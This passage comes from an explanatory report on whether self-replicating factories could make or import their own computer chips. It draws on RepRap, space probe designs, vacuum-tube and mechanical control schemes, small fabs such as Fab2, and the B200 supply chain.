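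Chips also make the second gap harder to close. The 18-element factory needs so little soil because its designers left out most elements, whereas modern chipmaking uses dozens, including copper, tungsten and hafnium. The chips contain only tiny quantities of these, but a factory with a modern fab would still need a source for each element.

### RepRap, a printer that prints its own parts

The best-known attempt to build a self-replicating machine on Earth is RepRap, a desktop 3D printer whose name is short for "replicating rapid-prototyper". Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, put the idea online in February 2004. According to the project's website, the cheapest commercial 3D printer then cost about €30,000. Bowyer wanted a machine that cost a few hundred euros and could make most of the parts for another one.

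The RepRap printer was designed to rely on people. In *RepRap*, Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) explain that this design was based on biology, where almost every species depends on others to survive and breed. Clover, for example, needs bees to pollinate it and gives them nectar in return. Similarly, RepRap would print the parts, people would assemble them, and the printer would make useful goods for those people. Jones and colleagues accept that a machine sent into space should be as independent as possible, but see no reason for one on Earth to follow a strategy that has almost died out in evolution.

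The team chose its manufacturing process by asking what the printer might one day make for itself. They ruled out processes that used lasers, which the printer was unlikely to be able to make, and inkjet heads, which it probably couldn't make at first. Machine tools cut metal with great force, so they need massive bases to stay steady, and those bases would also be hard to copy. That left a process in which a motor pushes plastic filament into a heated nozzle, which lays down the melted plastic in layers. Anything the printer couldn't make had to be cheap and easy to buy almost anywhere.

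Those bought parts included most of the motors and electronics in the first version, named Darwin. Its frame was a set of threaded steel rods joined by printed plastic pieces. Darwin could print objects up to 20 centimetres long, but the frame was more than half a metre across, and the plastic was far less stiff than steel. The motors needed magnets and copper windings, and the electronics needed chips. The smallest features the team had printed were about 1.5 millimetres across, at least 150 times as wide as the finest features on the first microprocessors.

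The first Darwin got its printed parts from a commercial machine. It then printed a set for a second Darwin, except for one belt tensioner. The second machine made that part for itself in about 20 minutes, finishing it in Bath on 29 May 2008. According to the *RepRap* paper, the copy worked as well as the original. Errors don't have to build up from one generation to the next, because people can adjust each new machine with screws. To do this they have to measure the machine with callipers, another item the printer can't make.

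RepRap makes 48 per cent of its own parts, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. This measure counts every part equally, whether it is a chip or a bracket. Including the fasteners, which make up 73 per cent of all the parts, lowers the printed share to 13 per cent. The percentage can also rise without any advance in what the printer can make. Gluing the machine together would get rid of the bolts, though it would make repairs harder. Some users replaced the ball bearings in the second version with plain bearings and reached 57 per cent.

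In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, the doctoral thesis behind the printer's mechanical design, Sells (2009) expected the share to reach 67 per cent fairly soon. Three new tool heads, for resin, conductive alloy and flexible plastic, could later raise it to 94 per cent. Sells left motors, cable, the heating element and some of the electronics to the "far-future".

The team did work on wiring. Bowyer told Petch, of the trade site 3D Printing Industry, that Sells had made circuits as a student by printing plastic with channels and filling them with a low-melting alloy. According to the project's website, the figure is now 70 per cent, not counting nuts and bolts, and future versions will make their own circuitry but not their chips. Transistors are to come later, but no date is given.

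RepRap spread quickly even though its builders had to buy the electronics. Four machines existed at the start of 2008, and two and a half years later the team's conservative estimate was 4,500. That is about ten doublings, or one every three months. Not all of this growth was self-replication, because an unknown share of the machines were printers that could make RepRap parts but not their own. The estimate relied on sales of electronics kits, which showed that there were at least 3,000 machines.

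3D printers never came to copy themselves fully, and commercial makers had little reason to pursue it. Printing is slow compared with injection moulding, according to the 3D-printing site XYZdims. Most large manufacturers chose other methods to make their printers' parts. Prusa Research, founded by the former RepRap contributor Josef Průša, was an exception and used rows of its own printers to make parts for new ones. In Raspberry Pi's *Meet Josef Prusa, founder of Prusa3D*, Průša calls this "self-replication at scale" but says he never tried to push it "beyond what is reasonable". In January 2026, Darwin's Theories Blog's *History of desktop 3D printing* reported that the company's printers still contained many printed parts.

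The free sharing of designs has also come under pressure. Fabbaloo's *Josef Průša Declares Open Hardware Desktop 3D Printing "Dead"* (2025) reports that Průša blamed Chinese companies for filing patents on every small variation of a printing method.

RepRap is good evidence that a machine can multiply quickly while importing all its chips, provided the economy around it sells them cheaply. It is much weaker evidence about whether a machine could make chips if it had to, because RepRap's designers chose a setting where it didn't need to.

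### Two designs for space

A machine in space has to carry its chips or have them delivered. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, a 2020 concept for a spacecraft that mines asteroids and builds copies of itself, Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein chose to have the probe carry its chips. The probe weighs less than 100 kilograms, not counting the supplies for its copies. A robotic arm collects metal powder and organic material, which the probe mixes into a kind of metal clay. A small 3D printer shapes the clay, and heat burns off the organic part and fuses the metal. The arm then assembles the pieces.

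| Module | Built from asteroid material | Brought from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, communications and instruments | Structures, connectors, antennas, amplifiers | Computers, chips, sensors, radios |
| Power | Supports for the solar panels, connectors | Solar cells, electronics |
| Replication | Mechanical parts | Circuitry, cables, any lasers and optics |
| Mining | Mechanical parts | Circuitry, cables, electrical parts of actuators |
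| Propulsion | Mechanical parts | Circuitry, cables, any lasers and optics |

The probe can build 47 kilograms of its own parts, roughly 70 per cent of its mass, but must bring the other 23 kilograms. Nearly all of the 47 kilograms is equipment for mining and replication. An ordinary probe without that equipment would weigh only 25 kilograms, so each copy made in space saves just 2 kilograms of launch mass.

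Borgue and Hein estimate that the design becomes cheaper to launch than a fleet of ordinary probes after about 17 replications, though their rounded masses suggest a figure nearer 23. Either way, the first probe would have to carry several hundred kilograms of spare electronics, and copying would end when these ran out. The comparison leaves out development costs, which would probably be higher for the self-replicating design.

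Making a slightly larger share would lower the break-even point considerably, to 7 replications at 75 per cent and 4 at 90 per cent. Borgue and Hein still have the electronics supplied from Earth, because they judged that printers for solar cells and electronics were too heavy and complex to copy on board, and that AI could not yet run the large factories this would require. AI has advanced greatly since 2020, which weakens the second reason, but the weight of the equipment is still a problem.

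Shubov's guided self-replicating factory, by contrast, receives regular deliveries of its most complicated machinery from Earth. It makes metal, plastic, propellant and simple machines from local material. "Guided" means that people run it, from computers on Earth if it is on the Moon or on site if it is farther away. The factory counts as doubled when its mass, power and output of machines have all doubled, even if nothing in it is an exact copy.

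Shubov applies the same rule to other difficult parts. Turbines and solar cells also come from Earth. Making solar cells involves depositing layers of semiconductor less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which may be too difficult for a lunar base, although the base makes the glass that covers the cells. Shubov concedes that deliveries may increase once the colony starts to grow exponentially. After 10 to 12 doublings, the colony makes almost all of its machinery, but Shubov does not explain how it would start making chips.

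### Could an isolated industry make chips at all?

Shubov is far more doubtful about a factory that needs neither people nor deliveries. It might require technology that was unimaginable in 2021, the work of trillions of experts, and the resources of a civilisation that had already spread through the solar system. Shubov raises these as possibilities, not estimates, for the whole factory, including its chips.

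People in the chip industry have made related claims about countries. Morris Chang, who founded the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said in 2021 that the United States could not re-establish a complete chip supply chain at home even by spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and that the incomplete one it built would be expensive. Chang knows the business well, but he built a company that profits from the current division of labour, and he was talking about an economy with human workers and ordinary commercial pressures.

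Chang and Shubov both base their claims on how much there is to copy. Neither identifies a step in chipmaking that works only in one place, and the world's industry as a whole already makes every machine that its fabs use. So although a 100-tonne seed looks hopeless if a country as large as the United States would struggle, the stronger view is hard to defend as a claim about what is possible in principle. It is much more plausible as a claim about an industry of limited size, or one with only a few decades to work in.

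### When imports double too

The main objection to relying on imports is that they grow as fast as the factory does, so a supply that is trivial for the first copy may be impossible for the thousandth. In Metzger and colleagues' lunar model, imports rose exponentially unless chips were made on the Moon.

Suppose a 100-tonne seed doubles every year. In year n it adds 100 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ tonnes of new industry, and it has to import a fixed share of that mass. The table compares a 4 per cent share, the low end of the old estimates for vitamin parts, with an assumed 0.01 per cent for chips alone.

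| Doubling | New industry (tonnes) | Imports at 4% (tonnes) | Imports at 0.01% (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 10th | 51,200 | about 2,050 | about 5 |
| 20th | 52.4 million | about 2.1 million | about 5,200 |

At 0.01 per cent, a 50-kilogram robot contains 5 grams of chips, or about 25 bare chips of one square centimetre. That seems a reasonable allowance, but it covers only the chips, so the factory would have to make its own circuit boards, cables, motors and bearings. It would also have to make its own solar cells, which both space designs import, or get its power some other way. It would need to import more chips to replace any that fail.

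On the Moon, importing even 4 per cent soon becomes impractical. Shubov reports that rockets launched 16,200 tonnes of payload between 1990 and 2010, or about 800 tonnes a year. Launch capacity has grown since then, but the tenth doubling alone would require landing about two and a half times that yearly average on the Moon. At the $1,400 per kilogram Shubov gives for a Falcon Heavy, putting the imports for the twentieth doubling into low Earth orbit would cost about $2.9 trillion. Taking them on to the lunar surface would cost much more.

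With chips alone, the same trip to orbit costs about $7 million for the tenth doubling and $7 billion for the twentieth. The $7 billion would carry the chips for 52 million tonnes of new industry, at about $140 per tonne of industry. An industry of that size could probably pay for it if it had anything to sell to Earth. The total freight cost grows exponentially, but the industry grows at the same rate, so the cost per tonne of industry stays the same.

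A lunar industry would therefore do best to learn to make its vitamin parts in order of weight, heaviest first, and leave chips until last. Until the fifteenth doubling, a year's supply of chips would weigh less than 100 tonnes, less than a single EUV scanner. By then the industry would weigh more than a million tonnes and could spare much more equipment for a fab. If Earth's deliveries stayed at 4 tonnes a year, the industry would have to start making chips sooner. The imported share would have to halve with each doubling, and by the tenth it would be below 0.01 per cent, too little even for the chips.

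On Earth, shipping the chips would be easy. Five tonnes would take up a small part of one cargo aircraft, and 5,200 tonnes would fill roughly fifty large ones. Finding that many chips to buy would be difficult. The world's fabs use a little over 12 billion square inches of silicon wafer a year, or roughly 14,000 tonnes. If the 0.01 per cent were all bare silicon, the twentieth doubling would require more than a third of that annual total, and the twenty-second would require more than all of it.

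A robotic industry on Earth could import its chips for many years, as long as others were willing to sell them. Eventually, it could grow only as fast as the fabs that supplied it. To keep doubling every year, it would have to use fewer chips per machine or use its own robots to build fabs and their equipment.

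## The view that such factories should make simpler computing devices

If a factory can neither make chips nor count on buying them, some designers propose using a computer simple enough for the factory to make. A leading-edge chip has billions of transistors, but a machine that winds wire or moves soil can manage with a few thousand switches, and engineers built electrical switches long before they worked with silicon. The simpler computer would be bigger and slower than a modern chip and use far more power. How much that matters depends on what the factory has to compute.

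### A factory built on vacuum tubes

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University, has spent years working on a self-replicating lunar factory. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, published in 2016, he ruled out ordinary chips because a modern chip plant costs around $10 billion, uses about 30 physical and chemical processes, and needs a large stock of reagents. He also ruled out plastic transistors because they tend to be unstable and their ingredients would be hard to make from lunar material.

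Ellery proposes using as few materials, parts and processes as possible. This should lower r, which in Freitas and Zachary's criterion is the number of new kinds of part that each existing kind brings in. He builds nearly everything around two components, the electric motor and the vacuum tube.

A vacuum tube is a glass or ceramic container with the air pumped out. Inside, a hot wire heats a metal electrode to between 800 and 1,200°C. Electrons escape from the electrode and cross to a positively charged plate. In most tubes used for amplifying, a wire grid sits between the electrode and the plate. A small voltage on the grid changes the much larger current to the plate, so the tube can amplify a signal or switch it on and off, as a transistor does. Ellery's tubes need glass, tungsten, nickel and kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. The glass and iron would come from lunar soil, and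 the other metals from the buried remains of asteroids that hit the Moon.

Vacuum tube technology would have other uses in the factory. An electron gun, a kind of vacuum tube, can melt metal in a 3D printer, so the factory would not have to copy a laser. Tubes coated with selenium can detect light. Electrons escaping from a hot electrode can turn heat from focused sunlight into electricity at 5 to 20 per cent efficiency. Ellery prefers this to silicon solar cells because simple cells without doping would reach only about 1 to 5 per cent, and better ones would require much of the chemistry he is trying to avoid.

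A conventional computer made of tubes would be enormous, so Ellery proposes small circuits arranged as neural networks. Each electronic neuron multiplies its input voltages x by fixed weights w, adds the results, and applies a function f to the total:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ).

In the version Ellery built, f depends only on whether the total is positive or negative. A neuron like this can act as a logic gate. Suppose it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and it gives both a weight of 1 and adds a constant of −1.5. The total is positive only if both inputs are 1, so the neuron computes AND. Changing the constant to −0.5 gives OR, and a single input with a weight of −1 and a constant of 0.5 gives NOT. These gates can be combined to form any digital circuit.

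The factory would store its programs in magnetic memory, built from cores similar to those in its motors. To run a program, the 3D printer would read it and print a neural circuit for that job. The factory would not need a general-purpose processor, because the printer and its memory can produce the circuit each task requires.

Someone still has to find the right weights. In *The Machine to End All Machines*, a later account of the project, Ellery (2018) plans to do this offline with deep learning, and such training normally runs on chips. A tube-based factory could then have matter closure and copy its existing circuits indefinitely, but it would lack full information closure because it would need conventional computers elsewhere whenever it had to learn a new skill.

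Ellery deliberately leaves a small gap even in the matter closure. Making silicone plastic takes chlorine, which is scarce on the Moon, so he would send salt from Earth and have the factory recycle it. He regards this dependence on Earth as a safeguard against uncontrolled replication.

### What Ellery's group has built

Most of the group's hardware so far is for the motor. An early prototype used wires of nitinol, an alloy that shortens when an electric current heats it, to pull a rotor round. The 3D-printed plastic parts caused too much friction, so the group rebuilt the motor in aluminium and steel. The new version worked, but only at about one revolution a second, because the wires had to cool between pulls. The group went back to the ordinary electromagnetic design.

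By 2018 it had printed a rotor from plastic filled with silicon-steel powder. It had also made flat coils by photolithography, which removed the need to wind wire. The printed stator, the stationary part that supplies the magnetic field, was too weak to turn the rotor. Even with 900 turns of wire, it produced only 3 gauss, about six times the strength of the Earth's field. Ellery judged that 3D-printed motors had "almost been demonstrated" and that active electronics, meaning devices that switch or amplify, were less well developed.

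The group had not printed a vacuum tube. It had laid strips of molten aluminium alloy on silicone, a first step towards printed wiring, and was looking into printing a magnetron, a large tube that produces microwaves. It had also put a two-neuron circuit on a small desktop robot, which steered around obstacles. This is decent evidence that a few analogue neurons can control a simple machine, but no evidence that a factory could make them, since the group had printed neither the tubes nor the circuit.

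It also does not test the main claim about size. Ellery expects the area of a neural circuit to grow only with the logarithm of a task's complexity, while that of a conventional computer grows exponentially. If that held for surveying, mining and assembly, it would offset much of the tubes' bulk. However, two neurons are far too few to show a trend.

Tubes also burn out. *Are self replicating machines feasible* cites a BBC transmitter tube that ran for 232,592 hours between 1935 and 1961, but a computer needs all its tubes to work at once. If tubes lasted 100,000 hours on average, a machine with 10,000 of them would lose one about every ten hours. The factory would need to keep finding and replacing dead tubes, or use networks that can tolerate a few failures.

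*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) still describes self-replication as a near-term capability for humanity. The work on motors gives this claim some support. For the computer, the claim is a forecast, based on the fact that the parts are individually simple and people made them by hand a century ago.

### Machines without electronics

Some machines need no electronic control. In a music box or an old automatic lathe, the program is a shaped piece of metal, such as a cam, which is a disc whose uneven edge pushes a lever as it turns. Soviet and Russian Soyuz spacecraft carried a mechanical navigation instrument, the Globus, until 2002. A workshop that can cut gears can make such devices without purified materials.

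Jensen (2023), in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, applies this idea to a whole industry. A single rocket would deliver a base station, four robots called spiders, and supplies to a large asteroid. The spiders would build more spiders and many simpler machines, which Jensen compares to the technology of the 1700s and 1800s. Each simpler machine would follow a mechanical program and repeat one task. In Jensen's simulation, 3,000 spiders and more than 23,500 other pieces of equipment take 12 years to turn the asteroid into the frame of a space station almost 5 kilometres across.

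The spiders have modern microprocessors, and the seed carries several thousand circuit boards for them. Only about one machine in nine needs imported electronics, so a fixed supply of chips can support more machines, but growth ends when the boards run out. This works because the spiders do the jobs that require judgement, such as deciding what to build next and dealing with a jammed crusher, while the cam-driven machines repeat the same movements whatever happens around them.

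Printed plastic can also perform simple logic. In 2024 Jorge Cañada and Luis Fernando Velásquez-García, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used an ordinary type of 3D printer to make semiconductor-free logic gates from plastic filled with copper particles. A strong current heats the material and sharply raises its resistance, which falls again as the plastic cools. This lets a printed track work as a switch. Heating and cooling are slow, and the switches are huge compared with transistors, but they could be good enough to turn a motor on and off. A printer like RepRap, which has to import all its electronics, could in principle make a little of its own control circuitry this way.

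### Chips from a garage

The other route to a simpler computer is to keep the silicon transistor and shrink the factory. Chips from around 1970 had features about 10 micrometres wide, a thousand times coarser than today's finest features and far easier to make.

Sam Zeloof showed that simple chips can be made with little equipment. In his parents' garage, he made a chip with six transistors in 2018 and one with 100 transistors, with gates about 10 micrometres long, in 2021. He bought silicon wafers and chemicals and repaired second-hand instruments, so he did only the last steps of chipmaking himself and relied on existing industry for the rest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*, he later got features down to roughly 300 nanometres, though printing a line that narrow is easier than making a working circuit from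 transistors of that size.

In Japan, engineers on the Minimal Fab project, led by Shiro Hara at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, designed a line of small chipmaking machines for wafers half an inch across. Each machine is about 30 centimetres wide and performs one step. Wafers travel between machines in small sealed carriers that keep out dust, so the building doesn't need to be a cleanroom. Japanese companies sell these machines, which puts the project ahead of most small fabs. But many specialised firms supply the parts and materials, and the fab can't make any of its own equipment.

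### Fab2

Fab2 wants to do that too. Zeloof and the chip designer Jim Keller founded the company as Atomic Semi in 2022. It was renamed in July 2026, when it announced a move from California to Texas. It plans a "fab fab", a factory that mass-produces small fabs and the tools inside them. Customers would use the small fabs to make prototypes in hours. Tom's Hardware contrasts this with Terafab, the Tesla and SpaceX chip project, which could cost up to $119 billion and puts everything on one enormous site.

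Of the existing companies, Fab2 comes closest to a self-replicating chip industry, because it tries to make the machines as well as the chips. Its job advertisement *Manufacturing Engineer (Vacuum, Precision & Automation Systems)* describes a team that builds every tool itself, including those for deposition, etching and lithography. The company cuts its own metal parts, assembles its own circuit boards and makes its own valves and gas lines.

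Fab2 still buys some of its parts. Built In Austin's *Fab2*, a page of job listings, includes a post for someone to negotiate with suppliers and decide which parts to make and which to buy, and several engineering posts involve finding components. This is normal for a hardware company, but it means that "every tool" does not include every part of every tool. Assembling a circuit board, for example, consists largely of soldering finished chips and other components onto it. The milestone for self-replication would be a Fab2 machine that runs on chips made by another Fab2 machine, followed by a fab built entirely from such machines.

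The company's size is hard to establish. It has claimed 120,000 square feet in Austin for its headquarters and production, 30,000 in nearby Lockhart for the fab fab, and 25,000 in San Francisco. 商傳媒's *前科技高管晶片新創遷總部 奧斯汀成美半導體新據點* (2026), a Taiwanese report on coverage in the *Austin American-Statesman*, describes state filings for a $3.9 million conversion of an Austin warehouse, with about 6,000 square feet due to be finished in September 2026 and another 7,555 in February 2027. The newspaper found no state record of the 120,000-square-foot site, and the head of Lockhart's economic development corporation said Fab2 had no plant in the town. The sites may exist anyway, since a company can lease a building without telling local officials, but these findings are a reason to treat the fab fab as a plan.

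In September 2026 Fab2 announced a $500 million funding round that valued it at $3.7 billion, according to reports collected in Simplify's *Fab2*, a profile on a jobs site. The reports differ on who led the round. Simplify noted that, as of that month, the company had not disclosed any revenue, yields, customer numbers or count of fabs shipped. The funding gives Fab2 the money to try, but there is no public evidence yet that its fabs work reliably or that it can copy them.

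### Drawing chips with electrons

Small fabs have good reason to pattern chips with an electron beam, because electron optics are much easier to build than an EUV scanner and a beam needs no mask, so a designer can change the circuit and write it again the same day. Atomic Semi listed electron-beam writers among its lab equipment in an early job advertisement, although in newer listings under the Fab2 name it also seeks engineers who can design optical lithography systems.

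The drawback is speed. Resist needs a certain electric charge per unit of area, called the dose, and the beam delivers charge at a rate equal to its current. The writing time is therefore

time = dose × area / current.

At a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a current of 100 nanoamperes, the beam takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to expose one square centimetre. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres, so if the beam has to expose the whole surface, a single layer takes about 707,000 seconds, or just over eight days. A current EUV scanner prints about 220 such wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds, so matching it would take more than 40,000 of these beams.

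Real patterns often cover only part of the surface. If the beam has to expose a fifth of it, the wafer takes a day and a half. Engineers can also use a more sensitive resist, which needs a lower dose, but the random arrival of electrons limits how far they can reduce it. A dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre puts about 620 electrons on a square 10 nanometres wide, and that number varies randomly by about 4 per cent from one square to the next. At a hundredth of the dose, only about six electrons arrive, the variation is around 40 per cent, and the edges of the pattern become ragged or lines break.

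For a square 300 nanometres wide, the lower dose still supplies 5,600 electrons, with a variation of just over 1 per cent. Coarse chips can therefore use much faster resists and tolerate stronger, blurrier beams. The speed limit is severe for leading-edge chips but fairly mild for the chips a small fab would make first.

Using more beams also speeds up writing. The chip industry's mask-writing machines use about 260,000 beams at once, but the beams share a total current of only around 1 microampere, because electrons packed more tightly repel one another and blur the image. At that current, the fully exposed wafer would still take about 20 hours. The Dutch company Mapper spent years developing a many-beam machine for writing directly on wafers and went bankrupt in 2018.

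A self-replicating factory could often avoid the problem. Because it would need thousands of identical controllers, it could write a mask once with an electron beam and then copy the pattern with light, as the rest of the industry does. The optics are simple for features of a few micrometres. Writing every chip directly makes most sense for prototypes, which is the business Fab2 has chosen.

Even without masks, one beam could write many chips if they were small. A controller chip with an area of a tenth of a square centimetre and ten layers would take 1,000 seconds to write at the full dose. A factory that needed 10,000 of these chips for each copy of itself could write them all in 116 days, leaving aside faulty chips and the time spent loading and aligning wafers.

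### Running a factory and running AI

Controlling individual machines takes little computing. In 1952, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a milling machine that followed instructions on punched tape. Its control system used a few hundred vacuum tubes and many relays. Early RepRap printers ran on cheap 8-bit microcontrollers. Ellery's tubes might be adequate for this kind of work, and chips from a garage fab like Zeloof's would easily be enough if they had somewhat more transistors than his.

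Advanced AI is at the other extreme. Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI processor, performs about 2.25 million billion 16-bit operations a second and draws about 1 kilowatt. The table below gives rough estimates of what it would take to match one B200 in raw arithmetic. Simple devices would compare even less favourably with newer processors, which are faster.

| Device | Number needed | Power needed |
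|---|---|---|
| Vacuum-tube computers like ENIAC (1945) | 450 billion computers | 67 million gigawatts |
| General-purpose processors with 350-nanometre features (mid-1990s) | 11 million chips | 1 gigawatt |
| Custom arithmetic chips with the same features | 22,500 chips | 225 kilowatts, without memory |
| Nvidia B200 | 1 | 1 kilowatt |

ENIAC, an early American computer with about 17,500 tubes, used 150 kilowatts and could do 5,000 additions a second. The power in the first row is nearly 20,000 times the world's electricity generation. The second row is based on ASCI Red, an American supercomputer of 1997 whose 9,298 Intel processors drew about 850 kilowatts before cooling. Its arithmetic was more precise than AI needs, so the comparison somewhat understates its efficiency.

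The third row is for a hypothetical chip designed for AI and made with 1990s equipment. It would have 5 million transistors, divided into 500 units that each do 100 million multiply-and-add operations a second, and would use 10 watts. Specialising the design cuts the number of chips by a factor of 500. Memory would then be at least as big a problem. The B200 has about 192 gigabytes, and matching that would take roughly 24,000 of the 64-megabit memory chips of the mid-1990s, whose manufacturing process has its own difficulties.

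Ellery's analogue neurons would do much better than ENIAC, since a resistor can multiply by letting current through. But each weight needs its own resistor, so a large language model with 100 billion weights would need 100 billion resistors. A printer that laid down a thousand a second would take more than three years to make them.

The hardest case to judge is a robot that has to see what it is doing, which needs more computing than a milling machine but less than a large AI model. Suppose its neural network has 3 billion weights stored at one byte each, and that it makes ten decisions a second, each based on 300 pieces of input such as patches of a camera image. It would need about 18,000 billion operations a second. This would take 180 of the custom chips and about 360 memory chips, which together would use around 2 kilowatts. The chips would fill a cabinet and have to control the robot's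 limbs by radio, but this is plausible. If each chip measured a square centimetre and had 20 layers, one electron beam at the full dose would need about four months to write the set for a single robot. With masks or faster resist, it would take far less time.

Simple chips could therefore support a factory with capable robots, but its computers would be large and use a lot of power. These chips are very poorly suited to training or running the most advanced AI. Replacing 100,000 B200s with the custom chips would take more than 2 billion chips and 22 gigawatts, before adding memory. The seed in NASA's 1980 design had about 2 megawatts, so the arithmetic chips needed to match one B200 would use more than a tenth of its power.

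A designer can mix the approaches, as Jensen does. The factory could make controllers for its pumps, furnaces and machine tools, which account for most of the demand for chips, and import a small number of advanced processors for planning and for training new skills. If deliveries stopped, the factory could keep making the machines it could already build, but designing new ones would be much harder.

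## How much of the chip supply chain would have to be copied

Whether a self-replicating factory should make chips locally, import them or replace them with something cruder depends heavily on how much industry is needed to make a chip. Tracing the supply chain back from a finished AI processor gives a rough idea.

### One AI processor, taken apart

Nvidia's B200 contains at least 74 chips, though it looks like one. Two are large logic chips, which do the arithmetic. Each covers about 800 square millimetres, close to the largest area a scanner can print in one exposure. Next to them are eight stacks of memory, each with eight memory chips on top of a chip that controls the stack.

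The B200's logic chips come from TSMC, and only Samsung and Intel have processes of a similar class. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's stacked memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*, companies normally make logic and memory in different fabs with different processes, then package and test them at other sites. A B200 therefore needs at least two kinds of fab and a packaging plant. The base of its package has many thin layers of wiring, and the Japanese company Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the insulating film used between such layers.

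In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association counted more than 50 types of equipment and as many as 300 materials in chip manufacturing. Leading-edge processes have grown more complicated since then, so both numbers are probably too low for the B200. Kiplinger's *Five Questions About SpaceX's Computer Chip Ambitions* puts the number of suppliers in the thousands.

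| What the processor needs | Main suppliers | What those suppliers need in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens (Germany) | Computers, programmers, data from the fab |
| Masks | Chipmakers' own mask shops; blank plates for EUV from Hoya and AGC (Japan) | Electron-beam writers, inspection machines, very flat glass |
| Wafers | Five companies in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea | Purified silicon, quartz crucibles, crystal furnaces, polishers |
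| Resist | Mostly Japanese chemical companies | Speciality polymers and solvents |
| Gases and liquid chemicals | Companies in many countries | Air-separation plants, chemical works, purifiers |
| Deposition and etching machines | Applied Materials and Lam Research (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Vacuum chambers, pumps, valves, power supplies |
| EUV scanners | ASML (Netherlands) | Lasers, mirrors, precision motors |
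| Inspection machines | KLA (United States), Lasertec (Japan) | Lasers, lenses, image sensors |

Design software would be the easiest part of the supply chain to copy. A robotic industry that had the code could duplicate it with almost no effort, although it would also need measurements of how a particular fab's transistors behave for the software to use.

Masks are harder. A chip like the B200 takes roughly 80 of them, perhaps 15 of them for EUV. Wang (2026), in *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says*, reports that memory chipmakers have started buying more of their conventional masks from outside suppliers, because AI demand has exceeded what their own mask shops can make. They still make the most advanced EUV masks themselves. They have avoided outside suppliers mainly to protect their designs, which a self-contained industry wouldn't need to do.

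The branches also depend on one another. In September 2026 ASML and TSMC announced a plan to replace the 6-inch mask, the industry's standard for decades, with a 12-inch one. The newest EUV scanners, known as High NA, print finer lines by collecting light over a wider range of angles, but with a 6-inch mask they cover only half the usual area per exposure. A chip of 800 square millimetres would need two exposures that meet exactly. *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target* (Huang, 2026) reports that TSMC plans a pilot line for the larger masks by 2031 and full readiness by 2033. The change would take seven years because the companies that make the mask blanks, mask writers, inspection machines and scanners all have to change their products to match.

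### Five elements or sixty

*LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, another appendix to NASA's 1980 lunar factory study, also contains an inventory, but only of substances. It lists five elements for electronics: silicon, oxygen, aluminium, phosphorus and boron. To compile the inventory for the whole factory, the study team started with the materials the factory needed, added whatever was required to produce them, and repeated this for each addition until nothing new appeared. The final list had 18 elements, 12 minerals and 11 further process chemicals.

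So a list like this can close quickly. But the team took its recipe for chips from a 1977 article in *Scientific American*, and the list seems incomplete even for that period, although the team was "unaware of any significant omissions". It has acids for etching and a gas for depositing silicon but no resist, which fabs of the 1970s used for every layer. Perhaps the team intended lasers to cut the patterns directly.

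A modern fab does the same jobs with many more elements:

| Job | 1980 list | Typical leading-edge fab |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor | Silicon | Silicon, germanium |
| Doping | Boron, phosphorus | Boron, phosphorus, arsenic |
| Wiring | Aluminium | Copper, tungsten, cobalt, tantalum |
| Insulation | Silicon, oxygen | Silicon, oxygen, nitrogen, carbon, hafnium |
| Light for lithography | None listed | Argon, fluorine and neon in lasers; tin in EUV sources |

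Intel estimated in the 2000s that chipmaking had used about a dozen elements in the 1980s and might eventually use 60. Most of the added elements make transistors smaller or faster. Copper, for instance, replaced aluminium in the wiring because it conducts better, and hafnium compounds replaced silicon dioxide in the transistor's gate because the old insulating layer had become so thin that current leaked through it. A factory making chips like those of 1980 could do without both.

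The quantities needed are often tiny. The lunar team calculated that 4 kilograms of boron would be enough for between 1,000 and 10,000 kilograms of chips. The team was more worried about hydrogen, because the seed could extract only about 200 kilograms a year, and the water, ammonia and acids would use all of it after a 5 per cent allowance for losses. That budget included just 700 kilograms of water. A modern fab uses several thousand litres of water on a single 300-millimetre wafer, mostly for rinsing, so the seed would have to clean and reuse its water constantly.

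Chipmaking depends on heavy industry for some materials, such as neon. The lasers in older scanners run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon, which makes up only 18 parts per million of the air. Companies collect it at the plants that separate oxygen from air for steelworks. Before Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukrainian firms purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon. A country with a large steel industry could add neon purification fairly easily. The Moon has no air to separate, so a lunar base would have to import neon or use another light source.

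Purity causes more trouble than quantity. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* assumes silicon of up to "nine-9s", or 99.9999999 per cent, and boron of up to 99.9999 per cent. Suppliers to leading-edge fabs now offer silicon with eleven nines. A cubic centimetre of silicon holds 5 × 10²² atoms, so at nine nines it contains

5 × 10²² × 10⁻⁹ = 5 × 10¹³

foreign atoms. A lightly doped wafer has about 10¹⁵ boron atoms in the same volume, which means that the accidental impurities amount to as much as 5 per cent of the deliberate ones. At eleven nines they amount to 0.05 per cent.

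The liquids and gases have to be just as clean. The best acids contain less than about 10 parts per trillion of each metal, and the rinsing water contains even less. Japanese companies sell hydrogen fluoride that is 99.9999999999% pure. Ordinary pipes would contaminate such chemicals before they reached the wafer, so fabs use specially polished steel and fluorine-based plastics, and they check purity with mass spectrometers that can detect a few atoms in a trillion. All of this equipment belongs in the inventory of what would have to be copied.

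### Down one branch: the EUV scanner

ASML is the only company that sells EUV scanners. Its most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus, weigh 180 tons, and cost around $250 million each, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

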